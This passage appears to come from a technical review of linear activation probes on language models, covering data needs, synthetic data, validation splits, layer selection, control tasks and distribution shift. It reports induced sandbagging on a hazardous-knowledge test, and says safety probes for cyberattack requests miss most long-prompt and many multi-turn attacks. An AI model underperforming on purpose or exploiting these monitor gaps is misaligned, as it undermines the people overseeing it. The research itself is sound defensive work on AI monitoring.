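The saturation point is the smallest training size after which no doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 AUROC. For the instruction concept, two of the four curves saturated at 350 examples and two were still rising at 590. For harmful replies, three of the four curves saturated between 110 and 350 examples according to the paper's text, but all four did according to its table. The saturation points are uncertain by about one step in the list of training sizes, because each measured gain has a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01.

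The instruction probes fell short because of the synthetic data they were trained on. The concept can be read linearly: when Checkervarty trained the same type of probe on the evaluation distributions, using cross-validation, it reached about 0.98 for all three concepts. Less informative prompts made the shortfall worse. With the general prompt, the instruction probes averaged 0.71 at 590 examples, compared with about 0.88 for high-stakes and 0.89 for harmful replies.

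He repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. High-stakes probes were within 0.04 of their final score by 110 examples on all three models. Instruction probes were still improving past 350 examples on the 8B and 12B models and learned almost nothing on the 1B model. The harmful-reply result replicated less well, with probes saturating at 170 examples on Mistral-NeMo but beyond 590 on the other two.

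### The half-gain size

A saturation point depends on which sizes the researcher tried and on the threshold of 0.01. Checkervarty therefore also fitted a smooth curve to the scores on each evaluation set:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the floor, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. At n = m the fraction equals one half, so m is the half-gain size.

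When L = 0.5, U = 0.9 and k = 1, a curve with m = 22 gives 0.70 at 22 examples, 0.81 at 80 and 0.89 at 590. A curve with m = 164 gives 0.63 at 80 examples and reaches 0.81 only at 590.

The half-gain size, m, measures how fast a probe learns, but it is too small to be the target dataset size. Under the formula, a probe needs n = m · 9^(1/k) examples to reach 90% of the gain. For k = 1, that is 198 examples when m = 22 and 1,476 when m = 164. For k = 2, it is 66 examples when m = 22 and 492 when m = 164.

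The individual fits are rough. For a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten, often because a curve still climbing at 590 fits either a high U and large m or a lower U and smaller m. Checkervarty also left out 68 flat curves, which have no half-gain size. Of these, 49 came from instruction sets that never got above chance, so the median of 164 excludes some of the worst cases for that concept.

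Across 383 curves, the evaluation set accounted for 42–45% of the variance in log m, mostly because of the concept it belonged to. The generator, probed model and prompt together accounted for less than 10%. Among the instruction sets alone, however, the generator mattered about as much as the evaluation set. The best generator for the instruction concept also depended on the number of examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's data gave the best probe at 590 examples (0.93) but trailed Llama-3.3-70B's at 80 (0.72 against 0.80).

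### How far one kind of example carries over to another

The instruction concept may need more data than the others only because its training mixture has more parts, since it has six evaluation sets and they have four each. To test this, Checkervarty treated each evaluation set as one kind of conversation and sorted the training examples by kind. For each kind, he compared the learning curves of probes trained on examples of that kind only, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind. He ran the test on generated examples and on real ones from the development sets.

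| Measurement (generated / real examples) | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, whole mixture | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| Share of the gain left without the own kind | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.51 |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and scored on the others | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

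A probe learns any single kind of example about equally fast under all three concepts. The concepts need different numbers of examples because they differ in how well a probe trained on one kind works on others. A probe trained on high-stakes clinical documents also works on tool-calling traces, but one trained on real examples of needless refusal is near chance on the other kinds of instruction failure. In a mixture of six kinds with little transfer, only about one example in six helps with a given kind, which roughly matches the half-gain sizes.

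Instruction needs more data mostly because of this lack of transfer. It explains 79% of the difference in log half-gain size with generated examples and 66% with real ones. The number of kinds can't be the whole explanation, because the harmful and high-stakes mixtures also have four kinds each and need far less than four times the data. The directions between the class means of different kinds were about equally close to orthogonal under all three concepts, so comparing them would not have predicted the result.

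The test can be turned into a rough budget. If a concept has K kinds and a probe trained on one kind scores an average AUROC of T on the others, Checkervarty multiplies the half-gain size for a single kind by

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R equals 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when it is at chance (T = 0.5). For a spam filter that has to catch five kinds of spam, R would be 1.4 at T = 0.95 and 3.8 at T = 0.65. If one kind alone has a half-gain size of 10, the whole mixture would have a half-gain size of 14 at the higher T and 38 at the lower.

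The rule came within a factor of two of the measured ratio for twelve of the fourteen evaluation sets on real examples, but for only eight of thirteen on generated examples, where it gave 3.0 for instruction against a median of 6.3. Generated conversations resemble each other more than real ones do, which makes T look better than it is, so a few real examples of each kind would give a better estimate.

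### More kinds or more of each kind

The usual advice is to spend a labelling budget on many kinds of data, based partly on results from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024). In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, they trained truthfulness probes on a collection of datasets and varied how many examples they took from each. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, while adding more datasets continued to help.

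The probe in that result was trained on ten examples from every dataset, so its full training set was several times larger and already varied. The result therefore doesn't show that ten examples are enough. Liu and colleagues suggest that the probes need little data because they are linear. But linearity alone is not enough, since Checkervarty's instruction probes are also built on a linear map and some were still improving at 590 examples. His measurements suggest a fuller explanation, which is that ten examples are about the half-gain size for a single kind, and with good transfer each dataset also benefits from all the others.

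Whether it helps to cover many kinds of example depends on how well the probe transfers between them. An instruction probe loses a third to a half of its gain on any kind left out of the training mixture, so overlooking one does serious harm to the probe's performance on it. A probe for high-stakes conversations loses about 5%, so covering every kind would help little. In both cases, adding examples of each kind helps up to a point. With a half-gain size of 7 to 17 and k = 1, the fitted formula gives roughly 60 to 150 examples per kind for 90% of the gain, and transfer between kinds reduces that number.

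A large number of examples does not make up for using the wrong kind. Bajwa and Poesio subsampled 1,500 synthetic examples per class for their high-stakes probes, all of them single user messages. Their best score, the 0.774 mentioned earlier, was on a set of 2,984 multi-turn conversations. Checkervarty's probes averaged 0.94 on the same set after training on 80 examples, generated with prompts that asked for multi-turn chats among other kinds. He used a 27B model and they used an 8B one, which probably explains part of the gap.

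His evidence comes from only three concepts, so ranking them by how much data they need gives little indication of how much a fourth would need. He also tested whether any of 118 properties of the evaluation sets' activations and related controls would predict the half-gain size, but none predicted it better than knowing the concept did.

### Synthetic examples and real ones

Researchers often use synthetic data because real examples of the behaviour they want to detect are rare. If the synthetic examples don't resemble real conversations, adding more does not make up for it. Checkervarty's fitted curves approached 0.99 to 1.00 for every concept with real examples of a single kind, but levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96 with generated examples of that kind.

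For instruction, a probe trained on 170 real examples across all kinds scored 0.93. Only the best of the four generators matched that score, with 590 synthetic examples. Real examples were not always better, since 80 real high-stakes examples gave 0.90 and 80 synthetic ones gave 0.92.

Changing how the generator works mostly changes the level U. Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read six evaluation sets and write five prompts for each. Scores at 590 examples differed by up to 0.23 between prompts for the same set, but the half-gain size stayed within a factor of about 1.2 for prompts that kept to the kind of conversation in that set. He also had language models search for conversations that the probe misclassified and added these to its training data. Ten rounds with detailed descriptions raised the scores of instruction probes by 0.12, high-stakes probes by 0.05 and harmful-reply probes by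 less than 0.01. No run produced a better probe than the best ordinary synthetic set for the same concept.

Synthetic examples can also give away the label through single words. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages produced texts that relied too heavily on specific words. They instead had it invent situations and then write messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also removed ambiguous cases and used a word-count classifier to filter out texts dominated by giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial". Their probe still flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not after they deleted the word "emergency". A similar word filter on Checkervarty's adversarial training sets made no measurable difference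 to the average score.

The same team tested how much a few labelled examples from the setting where a probe will be used would improve it. They took a probe trained on synthetic data and trained it for 20 more epochs on examples from the evaluation distributions, half of them high-stakes. Just 32 examples raised the average AUROC, and with more the probe overtook a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained first on synthetic data did better than one trained on the real examples alone. For a spam filter, this suggests training on whatever data is available and then on a few dozen labelled emails from the actual mailbox.

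They also found that mean pooling worked best on small datasets, while attention and softmax pooling needed a minimum amount of data to outperform it. Ten or twenty conversations provide little evidence about which tokens an attention probe should weight.

### A handful of positives and many negatives

In monitoring, negative examples are often plentiful while positive ones are scarce. A company may have thousands of ordinary conversations and three examples of the behaviour it is worried about. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether the extra negatives help. As negatives, their spam probes on Gemma-2-9b used 1,750 genuine emails from Enron-Spam, and their honesty probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used 340 honest answers from MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. For comparison, they trained probes with equal numbers of negatives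 and positives. They tested on balanced sets and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

| Positives and task | Change in AUROC from extra negatives | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10, spam | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| 1–10, honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| 50–150, spam | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| 50–150, honesty | +0.007 | +0.041 |

Recall at 1% false positives is the share of spam the probe catches at the threshold where it flags 1% of genuine email. The figures are averages over the five probe types with the highest AUROC at 1–10 positives, so they may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

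The toy model above reproduces this pattern. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the error variance 2/n becomes 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. With 5 positives, increasing the negatives from 5 to 1,750 reduces the variance from 0.4 to 0.2 and, for δ = 4 and D = 100, raises the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97. With 100 positives, the extra negatives also roughly halve the variance, but the AUROC is already above 0.99. Adding negatives to a balanced difference-of-means probe can therefore remove at most half of the error variance, and reducing the rest requires more positives.

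The benefit did not clearly transfer to other data. On a set of spam text messages, the extra Enron negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031 with 1–10 positives, and slightly lowered both with 50–150. The probe may learn what one company's email looks like from a large set of its genuine emails, which is of little use for text messages.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam emails from 1 to 10 real examples. In the text, they report that 2x upsampling, meaning one synthetic email for every real one, worked best and added 0.026 AUROC, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. In a figure caption, they report that 3x worked best. These results can both be true, because the text refers to the five best probes and the caption to the average of 13 probe types, but they leave the choice between 2x and 3x unsettled. The text also reports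 worse results at 10x and 20x, although the method description lists only factors from 2 to 5. Some of the generated emails they read were nearly copies of each other.

Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positives. In a series of Qwen3 models starting at 0.6 billion parameters, the spam probes tended to score higher on the larger models, especially with 1–10 positives, though on the text messages the 1.7B model sometimes beat the 4B one. Checkervarty's results suggest that model size mainly raises the level a probe can reach, because the probed model accounted for only 1–2% of the variance in half-gain size. Tyagi and Heimersheim's comparison does not show whether a higher AUROC at ten examples comes from faster learning or a higher ceiling.

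### Scarce and noisy labels across 113 datasets

Most of these results come from tests on a few concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no datasets, including ones on spam, news topics, medical conditions and logical entailment. They probed the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of randomly flipped labels from 0 to 50%.

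Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could reduce the amount of data a probe needs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, and many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. If one feature were close to "spam", a probe might find it from very few examples. The researchers started with a set of ordinary methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and selected the one with the best validation score. They then checked whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the set improved the selected method's test score. It brought no average improvement at any dataset size or class ratio. In the tests with flipped labels, the validation labels were corrupted too, so they compared sparse-autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression and again found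 no improvement.

Small datasets also left them few examples for tuning the probe's settings. With more than 128 examples, they set aside 20% to choose the settings. With 13 to 128 they used six-fold cross-validation, with 4 to 12 they held out two examples at a time, and with fewer they had to choose the settings on the training data. With only two or three examples, a fixed, strong penalty is probably safer than searching for the best settings.

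Wrong labels increase the number of examples a simple probe needs. In the toy model, randomly flipping a share ρ of the labels in a balanced set multiplies the expected difference of means by 1 − 2ρ without changing its direction. Restoring the original ratio of signal to error then takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples. That is about 1.6 times as many for 10% wrong labels, 4 times for 25% and 25 times for 40%. At 50%, no amount of data helps. Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because the probe learns them along with the concept.

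Noise on this scale occurs in standard datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models judge 1,000 sentences from the CoLA acceptability data, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers found 13% disagreement. The models may be wrong in some of these cases, but with a few hundred examples of a concept, it could be worth rereading the labels before collecting more.

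### Prompting the model before probing

Tillman and Mossing reduced the need for labels by adding a question after each passage, such as whether the passage contains violence, and probing the last token of the extended prompt. They tested this prompted probing on a version of GPT-4o with four tasks: harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. It was broadly the most data-efficient method, and its lead over an ordinary last-token probe was largest with few training examples. They suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. In the toy model, this would correspond to a larger δ.

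Prompted probing needs fewer labels, but the model has to process an extra question for every text and every concept. An ordinary probe avoids this extra computation because it reads activations that the model has already computed during normal use.

A researcher who asks the model the question directly can also use its answer, which needs no labels. Tillman and Mossing compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" and found this a strong baseline, which probes beat only with enough training data. Adding 1 to 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not improve the answers, and tended to make them worse for harassment and violence. A probe trained on ten examples should therefore be compared with simply asking the model. On the factual questions, where the model judged answers it had written itself, all the probing methods did substantially better than asking.

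## Validation splits, controls and the choice of layer

Building a concept probe requires labelled data to fit the weights, choose the layer and other settings, set the threshold, and report the result. Any choice that raises the score on a set of texts partly fits the quirks of those texts, so the reported score should come from texts not used in the earlier steps.

| Data | Job | What happens if the test set does this job too |
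|---|---|---|
| Training set | fit w and b, compute means and standard deviations | the score can be perfect even for random labels |
| Development set | choose the layer, pooling, penalty and stopping point | the reported score is the best of many noisy ones |
| Calibration set | set the threshold | the false-positive rate matches its target by construction |
| Test set | report the result | |

The threshold should not come from the training set. Fitting separates the two classes' scores more on the training set than on new data, so a threshold that flags 1% of the genuine training emails may flag a much larger share of new ones. When labels are scarce, the development set can also serve as the calibration set. This does little harm if the set is large, because the threshold is a single number.

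In their evaluation-awareness study, Nguyen and colleagues used the same dataset to set their threshold, choose each probe's layer and report its AUROC. The AUROC of 0.816 for the probe they went on to use is therefore the best of 80 layers. Their results on other datasets are a cleaner test because the layer was already fixed.

### Keeping related texts together

A random split of individual texts is safe only if the texts are unrelated. Suppose a dataset has 100 email templates with ten emails each, and someone labels each template spam or genuine by tossing a coin. No probe can predict a new template's label better than chance. But after a random 80/20 split, the training set contains other emails from the same template as practically every test email. A probe that fits the training labels would therefore classify nearly all the test emails correctly. If all the emails from each template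 go in the same split, the probe's test accuracy drops to about 50%, which is correct for random labels.

Minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the property of interest, can make a probe's test score too low when the split separates them. In a random 80/20 split, about four out of five test texts have their partner in the training set, with the opposite label. A probe that has memorised the pair's shared content will tend to give the test text its partner's label, which is wrong. Bajwa and Poesio therefore kept both members of each pair in the same fold when they cross-validated their probes.

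Tokens from one text should stay in the same split, as should statements about one entity. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed a model's activations while it wrote out its reasoning. They copied each activation vector into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question directly, and labelled the vector by whether that answer was correct. On Llama 3.1 8B, 9,120 questions produced 1.77 million labelled vectors. Vectors from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so the questions are the independent units, and the study kept all vectors from a question in one fold. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) likewise splits its data by query word.

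Grouping becomes harder when texts are related in two ways. If a dataset fills 20 templates with 50 cities, a split by template puts every city in both the training and test sets. One solution is to hold out both four templates and ten cities. This gives 16 × 40 = 640 training sentences and 4 × 10 = 40 test sentences, and the other 320 must be discarded.

Texts derived from other texts also belong in the same split as their source. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by inserting short requests for help with cyberattacks into large amounts of code. Of 2,147 long prompts, 1,711 contained a request that matched one in the short training data, and removing them left 436. Synthetic emails that a language model writes from a real email also belong in the same split as that email.

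### How many test examples

An accuracy p measured on n independent texts has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

An accuracy of 0.90 on 200 test emails has a standard error of 0.021, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. Two probes that score 0.90 and 0.92 on such a test set may well be equally good. Halving the standard error takes four times as many emails.

Measuring a low false-positive rate requires a larger set. With 1,000 genuine emails, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10 false positives, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of 0.3%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision as the 1% rate would require 10,000 genuine emails.

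Related texts reduce the effective size of the test set. If m texts share each template and the errors within a template have correlation r, a test set of n texts has an effective size of n / (1 + (m − 1)r). For 200 emails from 20 templates and r = 0.5, that is about 36 emails, and the standard error for an accuracy of 0.90 rises to 0.05. A bootstrap that resamples whole templates accounts for this.

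Even a large dataset can contain very few test examples of a rare class. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, trained and tested probes on 36,308 Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, using 15% of the comments for testing. Only 39 comments are labeled "grief", so about six of them are in the test set. The study reports macro F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each class, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The F1 score for grief therefore makes up one twenty-eighth of the average, although its recall is measured on only about six comments.

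### Layer choice as a search

Sweeping over a model's layers means choosing among dozens of probes, and trying several penalties at each layer multiplies that number. The grammaticality study described earlier compared 256 probes for Llama-3.1-8B, with eight penalties at each of the model's 32 layers.

Suppose the probes on all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 0.90 and the test set has 200 emails. If the errors in the 32 measured accuracies were independent, the highest would average about 0.94, which is 2.07 standard errors too high. In practice the errors are strongly correlated, because every probe scores the same emails and neighbouring layers have similar activations. If the errors of every two layers had a correlation of 0.9, the highest measured accuracy would be only about 0.014 too high on average.

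*Character Information in Language Models* found that reporting the accuracy of the best of twelve layers, rather than that of a layer chosen on other folds, overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) rescored the chosen layers of 12 models on a separate test split. Nine models scored lower than on the validation data, and the average absolute difference was 4.3% of the score.

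*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that selection caused no optimistic bias, but its comparison gives limited support for this claim. The paper's ordinary procedure used a fixed setting instead of the best-scoring one, so little could inflate its result. The two differences reported, +0.005 and −0.026, are also well within the spread between folds.

Searching over random seeds has the same effect as searching over layers. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs with 100 seeds. The attention probe's weighted test error was 0.035 with the seed that did best on validation data and 0.018 with the seed that did best on test data. Reporting the second number would have cut the reported error by about half, but nobody could have picked that seed in advance. Chance explains only part of the gap, because they deliberately used different kinds of data for validation and testing.

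Iyer and colleagues acknowledge a milder case in their emotion study. They used 70% of the comments for training, chose the penalty on a validation set of 15% and reported macro F1 on the remaining 15%. But they chose the layer in a separate analysis of the whole dataset, which clustered the activations without using labels and then found the layer whose clusters best matched the 28 emotions. The test comments and their labels therefore influenced the choice. They describe the selection as "not fully nested" and treat the scores, 0.360 to 0.404, as evidence that the information is recoverable rather than as an unbiased estimate. The bias is probably small, because the best layer for clustering need not be the best for a probe, and the choice could even have lowered the scores.

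### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes the bias by repeating the whole selection inside each training set:

1. Divide the groups into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Within the other four, cross-validate every combination of layer and penalty and choose the one with the best average score.
3. Refit that combination on all four folds and score the fold that was set aside, once.
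4. Do the same for each of the other outer folds and combine the scores.

Nested cross-validation estimates how well the entire procedure works, including the choice of layer, which may differ between outer folds. To get the final probe, one runs the selection on all the data. With five outer folds, four inner folds, 32 layers and eight penalties, the cross-validation takes 5 × (256 × 4 + 1) = 5,125 fits, but they all reuse the saved activations.

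In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the code that Qwen3-4B had yet to write would pass its tests. He had 444 tasks and searched over eight layers and five penalties, with 50 random outer splits. The search selected layer 30 in 16 of the splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight, with the rest spread over the other five layers. This variation hardly matters, because the cross-validated AUROCs of the eight layers all lie between 0.873 and 0.878. The nested AUROC was 0.881.

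Di Cicco's 95% interval of ±0.008 reflects only the variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. With 178 tasks passed and 266 failed, a standard formula for the error of an AUROC gives an interval of about ±0.035 for new tasks.

Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layer without using test data, but with less compute. They cross-validated a difference-of-means probe on the training data at all 32 layers, took the earliest layer with the best AUROC, and used it for every other probe and test set. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) discloses that the layer it reports was the best on its held-out data. For practical use, it recommends choosing the layer on a small separate set of labelled examples.

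Probes from many layers can also be combined. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* trains a probe at every layer except the earliest (31 probes for Llama-3.1-8B), then trains a logistic regression to combine their scores. The regression must be trained on scores from probes that were not trained on the same texts. Otherwise every layer could appear to classify perfectly, and the scores would not show the regression which layers are better.

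Choosing the layer carefully helps more on some data than on others. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) covers two small models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On easy data, the layer made almost no difference because every layer scored close to 1. On harder data, the best layer beat the last one by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUROC, and in five of eight cases the best was layer 1 or 2. Some of the smaller gains may come from picking the best of many scores, but the last layer was never the best, so it is a poor default.

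### Baselines for length, keywords and input

Testing a probe on a clean split shows whether it predicts the label on new texts, but not what the prediction relies on, so the probe also needs to be compared with simpler predictors.

Length is the easiest confound to check. In Di Cicco's data, the number of tokens in the task predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657, and nonlinear models based on length do no better. He also removed the linear effect of length from each coordinate of the activations, using a regression fitted only on the training tasks, and the probe still scored 0.842. Length therefore explains little of the result. However, the tasks come in three difficulty levels, and a baseline that predicts success from difficulty level alone would be a harder test.

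The obvious keyword baseline for a spam probe is a logistic regression on word counts. If it performs as well as the probe, the activations add nothing beyond what a word list provides. Nguyen and colleagues compared their AUROC of 0.816 with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

Random directions drawn from a normal distribution with the same statistics as the trained probe scored 0.517 when applied at the same layer. They show how well the classes separate without any training, but for a fair comparison they should go through the same selection as the probe. If the probe comes from the best of 80 layers, the control should be the best of 80 random directions.

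A probe on the input embeddings, before any layer has run, shows how much of the property is available from the words alone. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained sentiment probes on Gemma 3 1B with 144 short prompts and tested them on 48 others. No sentiment word appeared in both sets, yet the probe on the embeddings was 100% accurate. Words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so keeping the vocabularies apart did not prevent the probe from using word meaning. The perfect scores at later layers are therefore not evidence of what those layers compute.

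Leung then changed the label so that no single word could determine it. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" counted as negative. A linear score over words cannot represent this rule. Let c be the score of "terrible", c + a the score of "wonderful", and n the change when "not" is added. The rule requires c + a > 0 and c + n > 0, which add up to 2c + a + n > 0. It also requires c < 0 and c + a + n < 0, which add up to 2c + a + n < 0, a contradiction. Accuracy was exactly 0.5 at the embeddings and rose to 1.0 by layer 8, so in this case the early layers made the property readable.

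### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe may learn a task by memorising its training examples instead of reading a property that the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, in any context. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

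selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes tag words about equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on both the real and the control task.

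The control task works because the same words recur in the test data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, omits this condition and describes the method as assigning random labels to inputs. If someone shuffles spam labels email by email, nothing a probe learns from the training emails helps it label the test emails, so any probe will score about 0.5, however flexible it is. However, running the entire procedure on shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, shows how far selection alone lifts the score above 0.5.

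One shuffle of the labels is not enough on a small test set. Leung reports a selectivity, the probe's accuracy minus the control's, of 0.73 at one layer. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the control probe, trained on shuffled labels, must have scored 0.27 or less, far below chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averages over ten shuffles. For numerical targets, it replaces the difference in accuracy with 1 − (probe error / control error). If the probe is off by 200 km on average and the control by 800 km, the score is 0.75.

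Control tasks can also target a specific shortcut. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, vectors from early in the reasoning produce the correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by estimating each vector's position. Their first control gives all vectors at one position the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the two controls, so position accounts for only part of the signal.

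*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what selectivity measures. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task for part-of-speech tags, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap is its selectivity, and it would rank the probe as the worst in the paper, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that activations may contain the information needed for the control task even though its labels are random, because they encode which word is present. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, but not that it did. The comparison is still informative for linear probes on a single hookpoint, because the probe and its control have the same capacity and input.

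### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by how much it compresses the labels. They count the bits that someone with the activations and labels must send so that someone with only the activations can recover every label. If a property is easy to read from the activations, a probe trained on a few labels predicts the rest, so few more bits are needed.

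Their online code sends the labels in blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. The first block costs log₂K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. After each block, both people train the same probe on all the labels so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block:

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i from 1 to S − 1

If 100 emails are split into blocks ending at 10, 20, 40 and 100, the first ten labels take 10 bits. If the successive probes give the correct labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95, the remaining blocks take 5.1, 4.7 and 4.4 bits. The total is about 24 bits, compared with 100 without a probe. A probe that learned more slowly would need more bits even if it reached the same final accuracy, so the code length summarises the learning curve in one number.

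Voita and Titov applied the online code to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using probes with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, while the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. That is about 0.10 and 0.56 bits per label, compared with 5.49 bits for a uniform guess among 45 tags. At the input layer, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3% against 93.7%), but its labels still took more bits (302 kilobits against 173). The online code uses ordinary probe training on growing subsets of the data, from 0.1% to 100% in their experiments.

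### Information the model may not use

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. The information may just correlate with something the model does use, or an early layer may have written it to the residual stream without any later layer reading it.

Testing whether a model uses the direction a probe finds requires an intervention. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then added their probe directions to the residual stream to see whether changing the model's representation of being tested would restore its performance. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The result is consistent with these directions playing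 little part in the behaviour, but doesn't prove it, because the team tried only four steering strengths and the best direction for detection is often a poor one for steering, as Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of estimators showed.

A linear probe can also fail when the activations do affect the model's answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested Qwen 2.5 7B on a task that asks about causes, where the probe scored 0.524, close to chance. They also used the same labelled vectors to build a direction for each question, and rotating the model's activation towards it raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. This method can't improve the model in practice, because each direction depended on knowing the correct answer to its question. But the result shows that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the activations have no effect on the answer.

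A probe used to filter spam needs only a correlation that persists, whether or not the model uses it. To claim that the model "knows" an email is spam, or acts on that knowledge, researchers also need evidence from an intervention.

### When the inputs change

Correlations often do not hold under distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on 3,175 examples, almost all short, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested the probes on several other kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens.

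| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, maximum of rolling means | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean fails because long prompts dilute the score of a harmful request. If a request of 100 tokens scores +10 per token and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1, the average is −0.999. The maximum raises more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, the false alarm rate is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 harmless tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Taking the maximum of rolling means largely avoids both problems. Training on long prompts also works, but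 it cost 22 times as much.

Nearly all the miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 prompts. The 3.03% would then be seven misses, and the true rate could lie between about 1% and 6%. The linear probes may also have been at a disadvantage, because the team had tuned its training settings for larger probes. On a separate collection of datasets, its linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. But the attention probe also missed most long attacks, so poor tuning cannot be the main cause of the misses.

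The shift to attacks spread over several turns was difficult, as was the shift in length. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 63% of these multi-turn attacks, and the probe with rolling means missed 26%. The training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks.

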